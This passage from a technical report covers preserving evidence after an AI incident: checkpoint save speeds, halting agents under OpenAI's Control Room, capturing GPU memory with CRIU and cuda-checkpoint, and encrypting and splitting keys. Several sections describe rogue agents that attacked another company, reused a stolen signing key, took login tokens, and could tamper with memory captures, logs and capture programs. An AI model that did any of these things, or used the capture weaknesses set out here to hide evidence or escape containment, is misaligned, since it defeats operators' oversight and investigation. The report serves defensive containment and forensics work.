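| NVIDIA AIStore, fastest entry | 143 GB/s | 98 seconds |
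| Aurora's Lustre file system (2025) | 400–600 GB/s | 23–35 seconds |
| Microsoft's Azure Managed Lustre | 690 GB/s | 20 seconds |
| Everpure, 30 data nodes | 942 GB/s | 15 seconds |
| Aurora's DAOS system, 128 servers (2025) | Nearly 1,000 GB/s | 14 seconds |

The benchmark results are best cases. Vendors choose and tune the systems they enter, and the GPUs are simulated, so the times leave out the first copy. StorageReview warns that the 2025 and 2026 rounds are not comparable, so the small gap between Everpure and Aurora is not meaningful. The single-server times, however, would fall sharply on a real cluster, where many servers write in parallel. For example, 125 servers with eight GPUs each could save their 112 GB shares to local drives in 28 seconds, at 4 GB/s per server. The evidence would then be spread over 125 machines, and erasing any one of them during the cleanup, as OpenAI erased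 compromised machines in July, would leave the checkpoint incomplete.

Evidence from real training runs is harder to find. Glenn Lockwood, a strategist at the storage company VAST Data, analyzed storage records from 931 training jobs on 22 clusters, with models of 36 billion to 1.3 trillion parameters. The slides for Lockwood's *A Demand-Side Approach to Modeling Data Path Requirements for Training* give a median of ten minutes between checkpoints. The median background write took about a tenth of the interval, or roughly one minute. Lockwood turns this into a formula for the bandwidth a cluster needs:

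minimum bandwidth = checkpoint size ÷ (interval × share of the interval spent writing)

Saving a 14 TB checkpoint every ten minutes, using 10% of that interval, requires a write speed of about 233 GB/s. Lockwood had to infer from traffic patterns which activity was training, and the records do not cover drives inside the servers. But the records come from production systems, and they suggest that a typical large cluster takes about a minute to save a checkpoint, compared with 15 seconds for the best benchmark entries.

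### The 35-second stop

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* introduced a central system for tracking and stopping the models in the company's research. OpenAI says it halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job, a figure it repeated on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

To save 14 TB in 35 seconds, a cluster needs

14,000 GB ÷ 35 s = 400 GB/s

The best benchmark entries exceed this rate, but the 233 GB/s from Lockwood's medians falls well short. Slurm's default 30-second warning is even shorter and would require 467 GB/s. The Kempner Institute's forced-exit timer allows ten minutes, which would require only about 23 GB/s.

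The comparison would be decisive only if the stop destroyed what was in memory, and nothing OpenAI has published about Control Room suggests that it does. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, a monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of a job that should stop. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache of earlier permissions, and OpenAI wants to make the stop immediate.

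A stop of this kind cuts off the model's output while the servers stay on. If the job is reinforcement learning, the model can no longer make new attempts, but the weights and optimizer state may remain in the training GPUs' memory. The operator can then take a minute, or 20, to save them. If the training software treats a refused request for output as an error and exits, however, the state is lost. OpenAI has not said how its software handles a refused request or whether a halt order triggers a save.

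Control Room also stops model output if Control Room itself fails. This is the safe choice for containment, but it could halt many jobs at once, and they might all try to save to the same storage. Ten jobs with 14 TB each would take almost six minutes to save at 400 GB/s.

### When to save

An operator can save before stopping the workload, freeze it and save afterwards, or rely on the last routine checkpoint. Saving first gives the most complete record, but the workload keeps running in the meantime. An extra minute does little harm in an ordinary pretraining run with no outside connections, but it is hard to defend when agents are attacking another company. At an invented speed of 50 tokens a second each, 1,200 agents would write about 2 million tokens in 35 seconds and more than 80 million during a 23-minute save.

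But agents like these rarely need the long save, because a copy of their weights is already on disk, so the operator can stop them at once. A fast stop conflicts with a complete save mainly when agents act in the world as part of their own training. Even then, the operator can cut off their output first and save the training state afterwards.

Freezing is therefore usually the better choice. Leaving 1,000 GPUs idle for 23 minutes costs only about $1,200, at an assumed $3 an hour each. However, suspending every process with SIGSTOP, which Slurm can do, also suspends the code that would save the checkpoint. The operator then has to either copy the memory from outside, which is harder, or let the processes run again for long enough to save. A better design is to build a pause into the training software, so that it finishes the current step, stops training and starts a save. Like any graceful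 stop, this is unsuitable if agents may have tampered with the software.

Relying on the last routine checkpoint requires no work during the emergency, and it is the only choice after a power cut. If halts come at random moments, the last checkpoint is on average half an interval old. The background write adds to this, because a checkpoint is of no use until it is complete. When the halt also destroys the copies in host memory, the average loss is

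half the interval + the time to write

With Lockwood's medians, a halt loses six minutes of training on average, five from half the interval between checkpoints and one from the write time. A run that saved every 30 minutes and took three minutes to write would lose 18 minutes. A separate saving service that survives the halt would remove the loss from write time.

Six minutes of training will rarely change a large model much, so the older checkpoint will usually be good enough for replays. The optimizer state goes out of date faster. If each step takes ten seconds, six minutes is 36 steps, after which only about 2% of Adam's gradient average comes from before the checkpoint. The saved average would then contain almost no trace of what the last minutes of training were pushing the model toward. Those minutes may matter most if the alarm was about a sudden change in behavior.

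The interval between saves therefore matters to investigators, but operators choose it for other reasons. MLCommons bases its guidance on Meta's training of Llama 3, which had 419 failures in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs. MLCommons suggests about 20 saves between failures, or one every 9.3 minutes on a cluster of that size and one every 1.5 minutes on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. Each synchronous save on the larger cluster would have to finish in 4.4 seconds to keep the overhead below 5%.

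Lockwood's records show that operators don't follow such a rule closely. The number of GPUs explained only about 2% of the variation in checkpoint intervals, and Lockwood concludes that users seem to pick the intervals arbitrarily. How much work a given halt would lose can therefore be determined only from that run's settings.

Frequent saves also force operators to delete old ones. Saving a 14 TB checkpoint every ten minutes produces about 2,000 TB a day. A shorter interval therefore leaves less unrecorded time before the halt, but makes it more likely that the checkpoints from before the trouble began have already been deleted.

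### Hashing and encryption

Data saved as evidence also needs to be hashed and usually encrypted. If one processor core can hash or encrypt 2 GB/s, a single stream would take 7,000 seconds, nearly two hours, to process 14 TB. A thousand parallel streams would take about seven seconds, and 125 servers could run them using eight cores each.

Parallel hashing works only if the software divides the data. An ordinary hash such as SHA-256 processes a file from beginning to end, so more cores do not speed up the hashing of one file. With 1,000 separate shards, different cores can hash different shards at the same time. The single large file that gave the fastest writes in the 2025 comparison could not be hashed in parallel unless the software hashed it in fixed pieces and listed the results in the manifest.

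The best time to hash is while the data is still in host memory. The software can then hash, encrypt and write each piece in turn, and with a thousand streams for each task, storage will normally be the slowest part. If the operator hashes only after the write, the servers have to read all 14 TB back, and an error during the write would go unnoticed. Reading can also take longer than writing, as it did on Everpure's system, which took 29 seconds to read a checkpoint it had written in under 18.

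The file format affects both speed and safety. Andersen and colleagues compared Pickle, PyTorch's default format, with the newer Safetensors. Pickle wrote their largest checkpoint in 27 seconds and Safetensors in 35. But a Pickle file can contain code that runs when somebody opens it, while a Safetensors file holds only numbers and a description of them. On a cluster that agents have broken into, Safetensors is probably worth the extra eight seconds. Andersen and colleagues suggest writing in Pickle during training and converting the files later. An operator that does this with evidence should convert the files on an isolated machine and keep the originals, because the converted files will have different hashes.

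## Copying GPU memory and running processes

A routine checkpoint contains only what training software needs to resume. It leaves out:

- activations, the intermediate results of the step in progress
- an agent's working context, such as its KV cache
- passwords and keys that a program has decrypted for use
- code that an intruder has inserted into a running program without writing it to disk
- messages that one process has sent and another has not yet received

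Activations are the least important, because an investigator with the weights and the input can closely reproduce them. Inserted code may exist only in memory. Gan, Gao and Ding (2026) write in *Concordia* that long-running agents sometimes keep adapters, small trainable additions to the weights, on the GPU. An agent's weights usually stay fixed, but an adapter can change while the agent works, and a copy of the original weights would not show the change.

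To save all this, the operator has to copy the running program itself.

### How a capture works

The Linux tool CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace) saves a running program to disk and can later restart it from the same point. CRIU cannot read GPU memory, so NVIDIA supplies a companion called cuda-checkpoint. Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues (2025), in *CRIUgpu*, combined the two:

1. cuda-checkpoint blocks the program from giving the GPU new work.
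2. The GPU finishes the work it already has.
3. CRIU freezes the part of the program that runs on ordinary processors.
4. NVIDIA's driver copies the GPU memory into the server's main memory and releases the GPU.
5. CRIU writes everything to disk, including main memory, open files and network connections.

NVIDIA's *Checkpointing CUDA Applications with CRIU* demonstrates the method on a program that keeps a counter in GPU memory and adds one for each message it receives. After the program replied 101 to a message, NVIDIA saved it to disk, restarted it from the saved copy and sent another message. The program replied 102.

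The GPU finishes its pending work before the copy starts, so the copy shows the program's state slightly after the halt order. A long GPU calculation can also block the capture. By default, CRIUgpu stops trying after 10 seconds and attempts to restore the previous state. NVIDIA's *CUDA Checkpointing*, the manual for the current interface, also warns that a program keeps running if the pause times out. A timeout in an emergency would leave the agents running, so the operator needs a second way to stop them.

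Stoyanov and colleagues found that cuda-checkpoint cannot pause an already frozen program and waits until somebody resumes it. Slurm's suspend command probably causes the same problem, because Finn showed in *Reverse-engineering NVIDIA's cuda-checkpoint for faster cold starts* that a thread inside the target program does the copying. As with an ordinary save, the operator would have to let frozen agents run again briefly, and should cut their network connections first.

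### Speeds and failures

| Tool | Hardware | Program | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRIUgpu | One H100 | Training Llama 3.1 8B, 54 GB of GPU memory | 77 seconds to save |
| CRIUgpu | One A100 | The same | 146 seconds to save |
| CRIUgpu | One A100, then four | Training GPT-2 Small, about 10 GB per GPU | 13 seconds, then 55 |
| cuda-checkpoint | One RTX 4090 | Test program with 9 GB of GPU memory | 2.7 seconds to main memory; 0.5 after tuning |
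| PhoenixOS | One A100 | Training GPT-2 | 1 millisecond pause, against 726 for stopping to copy |

CRIUgpu's copying time grew almost in proportion to the number of GPUs in the server. At the speed it reached on H100s, about 0.7 GB/s, copying all the memory of eight 192 GB GPUs would take about 37 minutes. The copy would also need about 1.5 TB of free main memory, and many servers with eight such GPUs have only about 2 TB in total.

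Operators can avoid much of the delay by switching on a Linux setting that uses larger memory pages before any emergency. Finn found that cuda-checkpoint spent about three quarters of its copying time preparing blank memory to copy into. The larger pages removed most of that preparation time.

*PhoenixOS* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shortens the pause by copying memory while the GPU works. It predicts which parts of GPU memory each calculation will change and saves the old contents first. This suits a snapshot taken before a halt, but the workload keeps running during the copy, and the operator must have installed the system beforehand.

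A successor system, described in *GPU Checkpoint/Restore Made Fast and Lightweight* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2026), cut the time to save a checkpoint by 72% compared with NVIDIA's tool and 64% compared with PhoenixOS. It can also save only what has changed since the last snapshot, which made snapshots 87% smaller. The standard tools lack this feature. Stoyanov explained in an October 2026 talk, *Enabling Incremental Checkpointing for GPU Workloads*, that all the copied GPU memory appears new to CRIU, so it cannot detect which parts have changed.

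The most serious limitation is in copying large models, which run on many servers at once. CRIUgpu worked on a single server, and NVIDIA's tool did not then support NCCL, the library that GPUs on different servers use to exchange data. In April 2026, *Foundry* reported that NVIDIA's method still could not be applied directly to models spread over several GPUs, because it did not support memory shared between processes. NVIDIA's *Snapshotting GPU Workers*, the guide to a newer system for model servers, lists multi-GPU capture as a preview and multi-server capture as planned. Photoroom's *how we cut gpu cold starts from minutes to seconds* describes a stable release of that system in June 2026, so the guide may be out of date in places.

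Capture can also fail for less predictable reasons. A post on NVIDIA's forum, *Running cuda-checkpoint on SGLang fails on H200, but succeeds on H100*, reports different results for the same model server on two GPU types. NVIDIA warned that an error during capture with an early version of cuda-checkpoint could leave the program in a bad state, and promised to fix this in later drivers. An operator should therefore test capture on its own hardware and, in an emergency, save the logs and container disks before trying it.

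### Copies for recovery and copies for evidence

Engineers built these tools to restart programs quickly, so the tools often leave out what an investigator wants most. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues, 2026) describes snapshots of a model server that NVIDIA's software takes before the first user request arrives, when the KV cache is still empty. After an incident, such a snapshot would show how the server started but nothing that the agents did.

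*ModelLess* (2026) saves the state of each request without the rest of the program. Each token adds about 3 microseconds, so an agent's 200,000-token context would add 0.6 seconds. This is probably the best emergency method for agents whose transcripts are incomplete, if the operator has built it into its serving software. It saves only full pages of the cache, so the last few tokens may be missing, and it does not detect inserted code or stolen passwords.

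Using a recovery tool also means trusting the machine it runs on. cuda-checkpoint only sends a command to the target program, and NVIDIA's code inside that program makes the copy. Finn sped up the copying by loading extra code into the program. That code intercepted the driver's request for memory and supplied a different block. An intruder who controls the program could use the same method to interfere with the copy.

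Finn also showed that a finished copy is easy to alter. Using NVIDIA's counter program, Finn found the counter in the saved memory, changed it to 424242 and restored the program, which answered the next message with 424243. An investigator should therefore hash the copy immediately, although a hash shows only that nobody has changed the copy since it was hashed.

*UEFI Memory Forensics* (2025) reports that malware can feed false data to a capture tool, and that no software-only method can guarantee a reliable copy. It still describes memory analysis as worthwhile when investigators compare the results with disks, network traffic and logs. If a network log outside the agents' reach shows a connection that is missing from the memory copy, the gap suggests tampering.

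NVIDIA's newer interface helps a little by letting a separate program access and copy the target's GPU memory. Investigators could supply that program themselves and have it write the data straight to storage, without needing 1.5 TB of main memory. They would still depend on the driver and operating system of a machine that the agents may have controlled.

In NVIDIA's demonstration, CRIU ends the program after saving it, so investigators can't make another copy if the first is faulty. They should instead use CRIU's option to leave the program stopped in memory, and keep it there until they have checked the copy. They should never restart the copy on a connected network, because the agents could resume what they were doing.

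### Capturing from outside the operating system

Many cloud servers run workloads in virtual machines, which are simulated computers controlled by a program called a hypervisor. The hypervisor can pause a virtual machine and copy its memory from outside. Agents with administrator rights inside the virtual machine can't interfere with this copy unless they have also broken into the hypervisor, so the copy is better evidence than anything a tool inside the virtual machine can produce.

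However, AI workloads often control their GPUs directly for speed, in which case an ordinary snapshot misses the GPU memory. The operator could use cuda-checkpoint to move the GPU memory into main memory and then take the snapshot from outside. Agents could still interfere with the copying of GPU memory, but the rest of the snapshot would not depend on software they controlled. If time allows, the operator should also take a snapshot before running cuda-checkpoint, because the tool changes the memory being preserved.

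Special hardware can also read a server's main memory directly over its internal connections. This avoids relying on most of the suspect software, but someone usually has to install the device in advance, which is impractical for thousands of servers. *UEFI Memory Forensics* cautions that no capture method, including those that use hardware or virtualization, can be fully trusted when an attacker controls the machine.

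### Making sense of raw GPU memory

Researchers were recovering data from GPUs before today's language models existed. *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016) recovered images from GPU memory and cites earlier work that found leaks in several kinds of GPU memory, including registers. One group used the distribution of colors left in memory to infer which websites a person had visited. The 2016 paper notes that GPU memory has no labels showing where an image begins or what format it has.

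A raw copy of a model server's GPU memory contains blocks of KV cache from many conversations, but the table that links the blocks to conversations is in main memory, as Saereesitthipitak and colleagues explain. Investigators therefore need to copy both kinds of memory at the same moment. With only the GPU memory, they may be able to turn some blocks back into text but not tell which agent was reading it.

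Staeves and colleagues argue that investigators can obtain every item in their catalogue with established or adapted techniques, because AI systems leave traces in the same places as other programs. That is a fair description of logs and files, but the techniques for GPU memory spread over many servers are still under development.

### What survives a stop

When a program exits, the driver releases its GPU memory. The 2016 study relied on data that drivers had failed to clear, but newer drivers often clear memory before another program can use it. Unless the operator disables automatic restarts, a new copy of the model server will probably overwrite any remaining data before an investigator arrives. In one cluster of 918 GPUs, Saereesitthipitak and colleagues counted 5,762 restarts of model servers in 18 weeks, and half of those servers were ready again within 3.5 minutes.

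Saereesitthipitak and colleagues also describe a way to keep GPU memory after a program exits. A small separate service owns the memory that holds the weights, so a replacement server can reuse them without reloading them. Their system does not keep the KV cache. If it did, an operator could kill a group of agents instantly and still recover what they had been processing.

A GPU reset ends this protection, because the service's memory is lost too. Main memory normally survives a reset of the GPU alone. After a power cut, data in main memory fades within seconds at room temperature, or within minutes if someone chills the chips. Chilling is of little use for a GPU, whose memory is in the same package as the processor.

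### When the machine's owner cannot read the memory

Confidential computing protects a workload from whoever runs the machine. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's main memory with a key that stays inside the chip, and a GPU in confidential mode blocks outside programs from reading its memory. This lets companies run a model on rented servers without revealing its weights to the cloud provider.

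Encryption that protects a virtual machine's memory also blocks an emergency capture. A hypervisor snapshot contains only encrypted data, and the key disappears when the virtual machine stops. The cloud provider can still halt a customer's agents, but it can't preserve a readable copy of their memory without the customer's help.

The solution is to put a capture program inside the virtual machine before it starts. On receiving a signed order, the program pauses the workload, copies its memory, encrypts the copy for the investigators and sends it out. The provider can use remote attestation, in which the processor signs a hash of the software the virtual machine started with, to check in advance that the program is present.

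Attestation normally covers the software at startup, so agents that later gain administrator rights could disable the capture program. Some processors let part of a virtual machine run at a higher privilege level than the rest, and the capture program would be safer there. Some also have a debugging mode that lets the host read protected memory, but the customer has to allow it at launch and loses the protection by doing so. In every case, the customer and the provider must agree on emergency capture before the workload begins.

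### Sampling a large cluster

A cluster of 8,192 GPUs with 192 GB of memory each has about 1.6 PB in total. Writing it all at 1 TB/s, the speed of the fastest systems in the previous section, would take 26 minutes. At the 233 GB/s implied by Lockwood's records from real clusters, it would take nearly two hours. The full checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model is less than a hundredth of this size.

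Much of the data is duplicated, because many GPUs hold the same weights. An earlier version of PhoenixOS used checksums to find GPU data that was already in main memory. For a Llama 2 13B model answering requests, it identified 50.6 GB of duplicates in 155 milliseconds and had about 1 GB left to copy. Investigators could compare the weights on each GPU with the original file and save only the parts that differ, which would also reveal tampering. They would need a cryptographic hash, because an attacker can change data without changing a simple checksum like the one PhoenixOS used. This method would reduce copying less on busy servers, where the KV cache can fill most of the remaining memory.

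Another option is to copy only some of the servers. With eight GPUs per server, the cluster has 1,024 servers. Copying 32 of them would produce 49 TB of GPU memory, which takes 49 seconds to write at 1 TB/s. If the operator chooses the 32 at random, the chance of including at least one compromised server is:

| Compromised servers | Chance that the sample includes one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 27% |
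| 100 | 96% |

A random sample of servers is useful for learning about a widespread problem but will probably miss code that an intruder planted on a single server. The operator should therefore also copy the servers that the logs connect to the incident, without relying on the logs alone, because agents may have altered them.

Sampling individual servers can also miss part of the evidence, because a model that runs across several servers stores only part of a conversation's KV cache on each one. The operator should therefore copy every server that runs a given instance of the model. A sample also cannot replace a full training checkpoint, which is likewise split across servers.

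Messages between servers are the hardest to preserve. If the operator copies one server just before it sends a message and the receiving server just after the message arrives, the combined record will show the message as received but never sent. Pausing all the servers before copying any of them reduces this problem, but messages still in network equipment may be missing from the copies. Network logs from outside the cluster can fill some of these gaps.

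The operator can copy the first group of servers and leave the others powered on, paused and disconnected while investigators decide what else they need. Keeping the whole cluster in this state would cost about $25,000 an hour at the earlier assumed price of $3 an hour per GPU. A few hours would be affordable after a serious incident, and investigators could release servers as they ruled them out.

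## Encrypting the saved state and deciding who holds the keys

An operator may have to guard a checkpoint for years after copying it off the cluster. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) drew on interviews with 32 experts to identify how thieves could take a frontier model. It assumed that the model had to stay online for customers, and SecurityWeek reported its conclusion that protecting an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers is "currently not feasible". A suspect checkpoint is easier to protect because it doesn't have to stay online, so the operator can encrypt it, disconnect it and lock it in a safe.

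Once the checkpoint is encrypted, the main thing to guard is a 32-byte key. A key is easier to lock away than terabytes of weights, but much easier to steal unnoticed. RAND notes that many experts think hidden channels, such as a computer's radio emissions, are too slow to leak a whole model, though they could leak a key. At a hypothetical 1,000 bytes a second, 2 TB of weights would take more than 60 years to leak, and the key would take about 0.03 seconds.

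### Sealing a checkpoint

Security engineers usually encrypt large amounts of data in two layers. For a 14 TB checkpoint in 1,000 shards, the steps would be:

1. Each server creates a random data key for each of its shards and encrypts the shard before writing it to disk.
2. A hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without releasing them, encrypts the 1,000 data keys with a master key.
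3. The operator moves the encrypted shards and encrypted data keys to storage that the research environment cannot reach.
4. Staff decrypt a test copy on an isolated machine and compare its hashes with those of the original.
5. They remove the working copies and wipe the unencrypted data keys from the servers.

The HSM handles only about 32 KB of data keys, so it does not slow the save. AES-GCM, a common encryption method, also detects changes to the encrypted data, but it can encrypt at most about 69 GB in one operation. A 14 GB shard fits within that limit, but the single large file that some fast saving programs write would have to be encrypted in pieces.

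Logs, weights and memory images should each have their own master key. Investigators could then read the network logs on the first day without decrypting the weights, and the operator could later destroy users' conversations without losing the weights.

The hardware security module (HSM) must be outside the environment that failed. Thales Trusted Cyber Technologies' *NIST 800-57 Recommendations for Key Management Requirements Analysis* (2022) notes that encrypted data is not secure if a thief also takes the key. The signing key that agents reused against OpenAI in July was encrypted, but the material to decrypt it was in the same readable cache. The agents also obtained login tokens for the company's secrets-management service, so they might have been able to access a master key kept there.

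Removing the working copies is probably the hardest step to complete. RAND's list of routes to theft includes leftover training checkpoints and copies that a researcher meant to keep only briefly. Searching for the checkpoint's hash will find exact copies, but not a version converted to another format or precision. Staff also need to check access logs, look for other files of about the right size, and see which models are still running.

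Even a disconnected network can contact the internet by accident. One expert told RAND that this happened on secret government networks about 300 times a year. Unplugged drives in a safe avoid this problem, and 14 TB fits on one large hard drive. The operator should keep at least two copies in different places, since drives fail. Custodians can check the copies from time to time by hashing the encrypted files, which doesn't require the key.

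### Rekeying and its limit

The operator can replace a sealed checkpoint's keys at either layer. To replace the master key, the HSM decrypts the 1,000 data keys and encrypts them again under a new one, leaving the 14 TB of encrypted data unchanged. This is quick and is usually enough when someone with access to the master key leaves. If the data keys may have leaked, the operator has to decrypt every shard and encrypt it again, which takes roughly twice as long as the original save because the data must be read as well as written.

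Neither kind of rekeying protects copies already taken. A thief with the old encrypted files and the old keys can still open them. RAND gives the example of DVD encryption, which became permanently useless when its decryption key leaked by accident. Nobody could re-encrypt the discs people already owned.

Rekeying helps most when a thief has either an old key or the files, but not both. The new encryption keeps out a thief who has only an old key. If the thief has only the files, the operator should destroy the old keys, since any surviving copy could still open them. OpenAI has not said which layer it rekeyed after the July incident.

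A thief could also keep the encrypted files until better attacks exist. Both layers should therefore use symmetric encryption, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts the data, with 256-bit keys. A large quantum computer could break the older public-key methods still in wide use, but cryptographers do not expect it to break 256-bit symmetric encryption.

### Splitting the key

If one person controls the master key, that person can leak it, lose it or refuse to use it. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for dividing a key into shares. In a 3-of-5 arrangement, five people hold one share each. Any three can combine their shares to recover the key, but two learn nothing about it from theirs.

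The method works because three points determine a quadratic curve and two points do not. Suppose the key is 42. Real keys are vastly larger, but the arithmetic is the same. A computer picks two random numbers, here 15 and 8, and forms

f(x) = 42 + 15x + 8x² (mod 97)

where "mod 97" means keeping only the remainder after division by the prime number 97. The key is the value at x = 0. The shares are the values at 1 to 5:

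| Share | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 65 | 7 | 62 | 36 | 26 |

For example, share 2 is 42 + 30 + 32 = 104, which leaves 7. The holders of shares 1, 2 and 3 can recover the key with

f(0) = 3 × 65 − 3 × 7 + 62 = 236

which leaves 42 after division by 97. Any other three shares also work, with different multipliers.

A thief with only shares 1 and 2 can get as far as

key = 174 + share 3 (mod 97)

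For every possible key from 0 to 96, exactly one value of share 3 fits the two stolen shares. Because the computer picked 15 and 8 at random, the stolen shares make no key more likely than any other, however much computing power the thief has.

The number of shares needed determines how the risk of theft compares with the risk of loss. As an example with invented figures, suppose each holder has a 5% chance of losing their share during the investigation and a 5% chance of having it stolen, and that these events are independent.

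| Arrangement | Chance that thieves get the key | Chance that everyone loses access |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 5% |
| Five holders, each with the whole key | 23% | Below 0.0001% |
| Five shares, all of them needed | Below 0.0001% | 23% |
| Five shares, any three needed | 0.12% | 0.12% |

The figures for shared keys depend heavily on the holders being independent of one another. Five employees of one company all answer to the same chief executive and may keep their shares in the same kind of safe, so the real risk could be close to that of a single holder.

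The whole key exists on a single machine when the computer creates the shares and again when the holders combine them. Both steps should happen inside a hardware security module (HSM). A holder could also submit a false share, which would produce a key that can't decrypt the saved state. If a fourth holder joins, the group can try each set of three. Only the set without the false share will work, so the holder left out of that set is the one who submitted it.

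### Who should hold the shares

The table compares four custody arrangements. The times for urgent access are rough estimates.

| Test | Developer alone | Data-center operator alone | Court or regulator alone | Five organizations, any three needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | One target, perhaps already breached | One target, which may also store the files | One target, perhaps with many companies' keys | Thieves must breach three organizations |
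| Collusion | None needed; its leaders can open the model | A deal with the developer is enough | A few officials are enough | Three organizations must join in |
| Refusal | Can block an investigation | Can block it | Can block it | Three must refuse |
| Loss | One accident, unless there is a backup | The same | The same | Survives the loss of two shares |
| Urgent access | Minutes | Hours | Days | Hours, if holders are on call |

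A developer that holds the only key can also destroy the evidence by erasing that key, which takes a fraction of a second and leaves the encrypted files looking untouched. This is a good reason not to leave the only key with a company under investigation, even if its security is excellent.

A data-center operator is in some ways a better choice to hold the keys, because it is less likely to be at fault. But the developer may be one of its largest customers, and some cloud companies build competing models. The operator may also store the encrypted files, in which case one company would have both the data and the key.

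Courts and regulators have less to gain from reopening or hiding a model, but an office holding keys for several AI companies would be a very attractive target. RAND describes break-ins in 2011 at Comodo and DigiNotar, two companies whose keys browsers trusted to vouch for websites. The DigiNotar breach exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranian users. A regulator might protect its keys better than those companies did, but it wouldn't be secure just because it is a trusted outsider.

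Splitting the key among five organizations is therefore the strongest of these arrangements, if the organizations are separate. The developer, the data-center operator, a regulator, a court-appointed custodian and an independent research institute could hold one share each. The developer would then need two of the others to reopen its model, and could not stop the other four from investigating it. If the developer held two shares, it would need only one other organization to reopen the model.

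This arrangement is weakest when access is urgent. If a stolen copy of the model appears online, defenders may want to test the sealed original that night. Keeping the key holders on call and rehearsing the procedure would be safer than adding an emergency route that needs fewer approvals. RAND warns that companies often neglect the security of such routes, and describes how an attacker could deliberately disrupt an important service in the hope that staff will bypass their own defenses.

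The individual techniques are well established. Since 2010, ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, has required at least three of a site's seven outside keyholders to be present before staff can use the key that secures the top of that system. But no AI developer has publicly described splitting a frontier checkpoint's keys among outside organizations. Nobody knows how quickly five such organizations would agree during an emergency, or whether a developer would accept the arrangement without a legal order.

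### Running a sealed model without copying it

Replaying the workload requires running the model but not owning a copy of it. Secret sharing can't enforce this distinction, because any three holders who recover the key can decrypt the weights and then copy or use them without restriction. To permit running but not copying, the holders must release the key only to hardware from which it can't be extracted, and that hardware must be in a facility that prevents the weights from being taken out.

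*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public design for such a facility. This preliminary draft sets out requirements for Security Level 5, the highest of RAND's levels, which is meant to withstand operations comparable to 1,000 expert attackers working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft requires weights to be kept in "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks that run only code that staff have tested and signed. Two people must authorize critical operations. Hardware limits how much data can leave, so that even an undetected thief could not get the weights out soon enough for them to be useful.

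The limit works because a model is much larger than the text it writes. Suppose the enclave lets out at most 10,000 bytes a second. That is enough for 50 replays at once, if each produces 50 tokens a second at about 4 bytes a token. Copying out 2 TB of weights at that rate would take more than six years. A thief who compressed the weights to a quarter of their size would still need about a year and a half.

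Investigators would have to do some analysis inside the enclave, because a record of a large model's internal activity can take millions of bytes for each token. They would need to bring their tools in and take only the results out. Thiergart and colleagues therefore place interpretability research inside. They also suggest saving bandwidth by removing the model's reasoning from its answers before they leave. That would be a mistake in an incident investigation, because the reasoning is part of the evidence and a bandwidth of 10,000 bytes a second leaves room for it.

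Current chips do not fully support the design. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on the server's main processor, and commercial vendors do not claim to protect against physical attacks. Current chips also cannot stop an attacker from combining permitted operations to commit a theft. SecurityWeek reported in 2024 that hardware able to run encrypted weights without releasing them could be five years away, and the draft standard's target is 2028 or 2029. An essay from the think tank IFP proposes a national effort to reach Security Level 5. For now, an operator that lets outsiders run a sealed model has to rely more on guards, locked rooms and supervision than on the chips.

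Developers may object that outside examiners will learn trade secrets even if they can't take the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) supports this concern, finding that people can convey some valuable techniques in a brief conversation or by showing someone a screen, which no bandwidth limit would prevent. The operator can reduce the exposure by letting examiners send prompts and read outputs without seeing the training code. That would be enough for a replay, but not for an inquiry into how training produced the behavior.

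### Erasing the evidence by destroying the key

When there is no longer a reason to keep a sealed checkpoint, the operator can make it unreadable by destroying every copy of its key, which is called cryptographic erasure. The current US federal guidance is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88, Revision 2), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in September 2025. This revision added advice on which keys an organization can destroy for this purpose, how to wipe them, and when keys managed outside the storage device may be acceptable.

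Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in the July draft of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, explain the main conditions. An organization should consider the method when:

- it encrypted all the data, including any copies, before storing it
- it knows where the keys are and can wipe those places
- it can destroy every copy of the data keys, or the keys that encrypt them

They advise against relying on cryptographic erasure if sensitive data may have been stored on the device before encryption began. BitRaser, which sells erasure software, reports that the final text also calls for encryption of at least 128-bit strength and a detailed record of each erasure.

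Many routine checkpoints would fail the first condition, because training software often writes them unencrypted. Encrypting such a file later leaves the original on the disk, and deleting the original may not remove all its data. The operator then has to wipe or destroy that disk as well. A forgotten plaintext copy elsewhere also defeats the erasure, because it can be read without a key.

A spare key is just as damaging to cryptographic erasure, yet keeping keys safe involves making spares. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that AI chips might erase sensitive data when they detect tampering. If an HSM did the same, a false alarm could destroy the only master key, so a careful operator would keep a backup. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn against relying on cryptographic erasure when keys have been backed up or escrowed, unless the organization is highly confident about where and how others stored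 them. An enclave that ran the model may also hold the data keys, so it should wipe them after every session.

Secret sharing makes the erasure somewhat easier. If the key now exists only as shares, three honest holders can make it unrecoverable by destroying theirs, even if the other two keep copies. The key could also be lost before the investigation ends if three holders accidentally destroy their shares.

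The operator can also destroy the drives, which is cheap when the whole checkpoint fits on one or two. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against shredding or pulverizing storage devices that held sensitive data, because these methods can become ineffective as devices pack data more densely. They still list melting and burning as ways to destroy a device. If the encrypted files are in cloud storage, the operator cannot access the physical drives, so cryptographic erasure may be the only option.

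## Legal duties to keep evidence after an incident

An operator may be legally barred from erasing a suspect checkpoint. The European Union and some US states now require AI developers to report serious incidents, but these laws contain very little about keeping the model. In the United States, the duty to keep weights and logs comes mainly from ordinary litigation law, which applies to anyone who expects a lawsuit, including AI companies.

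### The EU limit on altering a system

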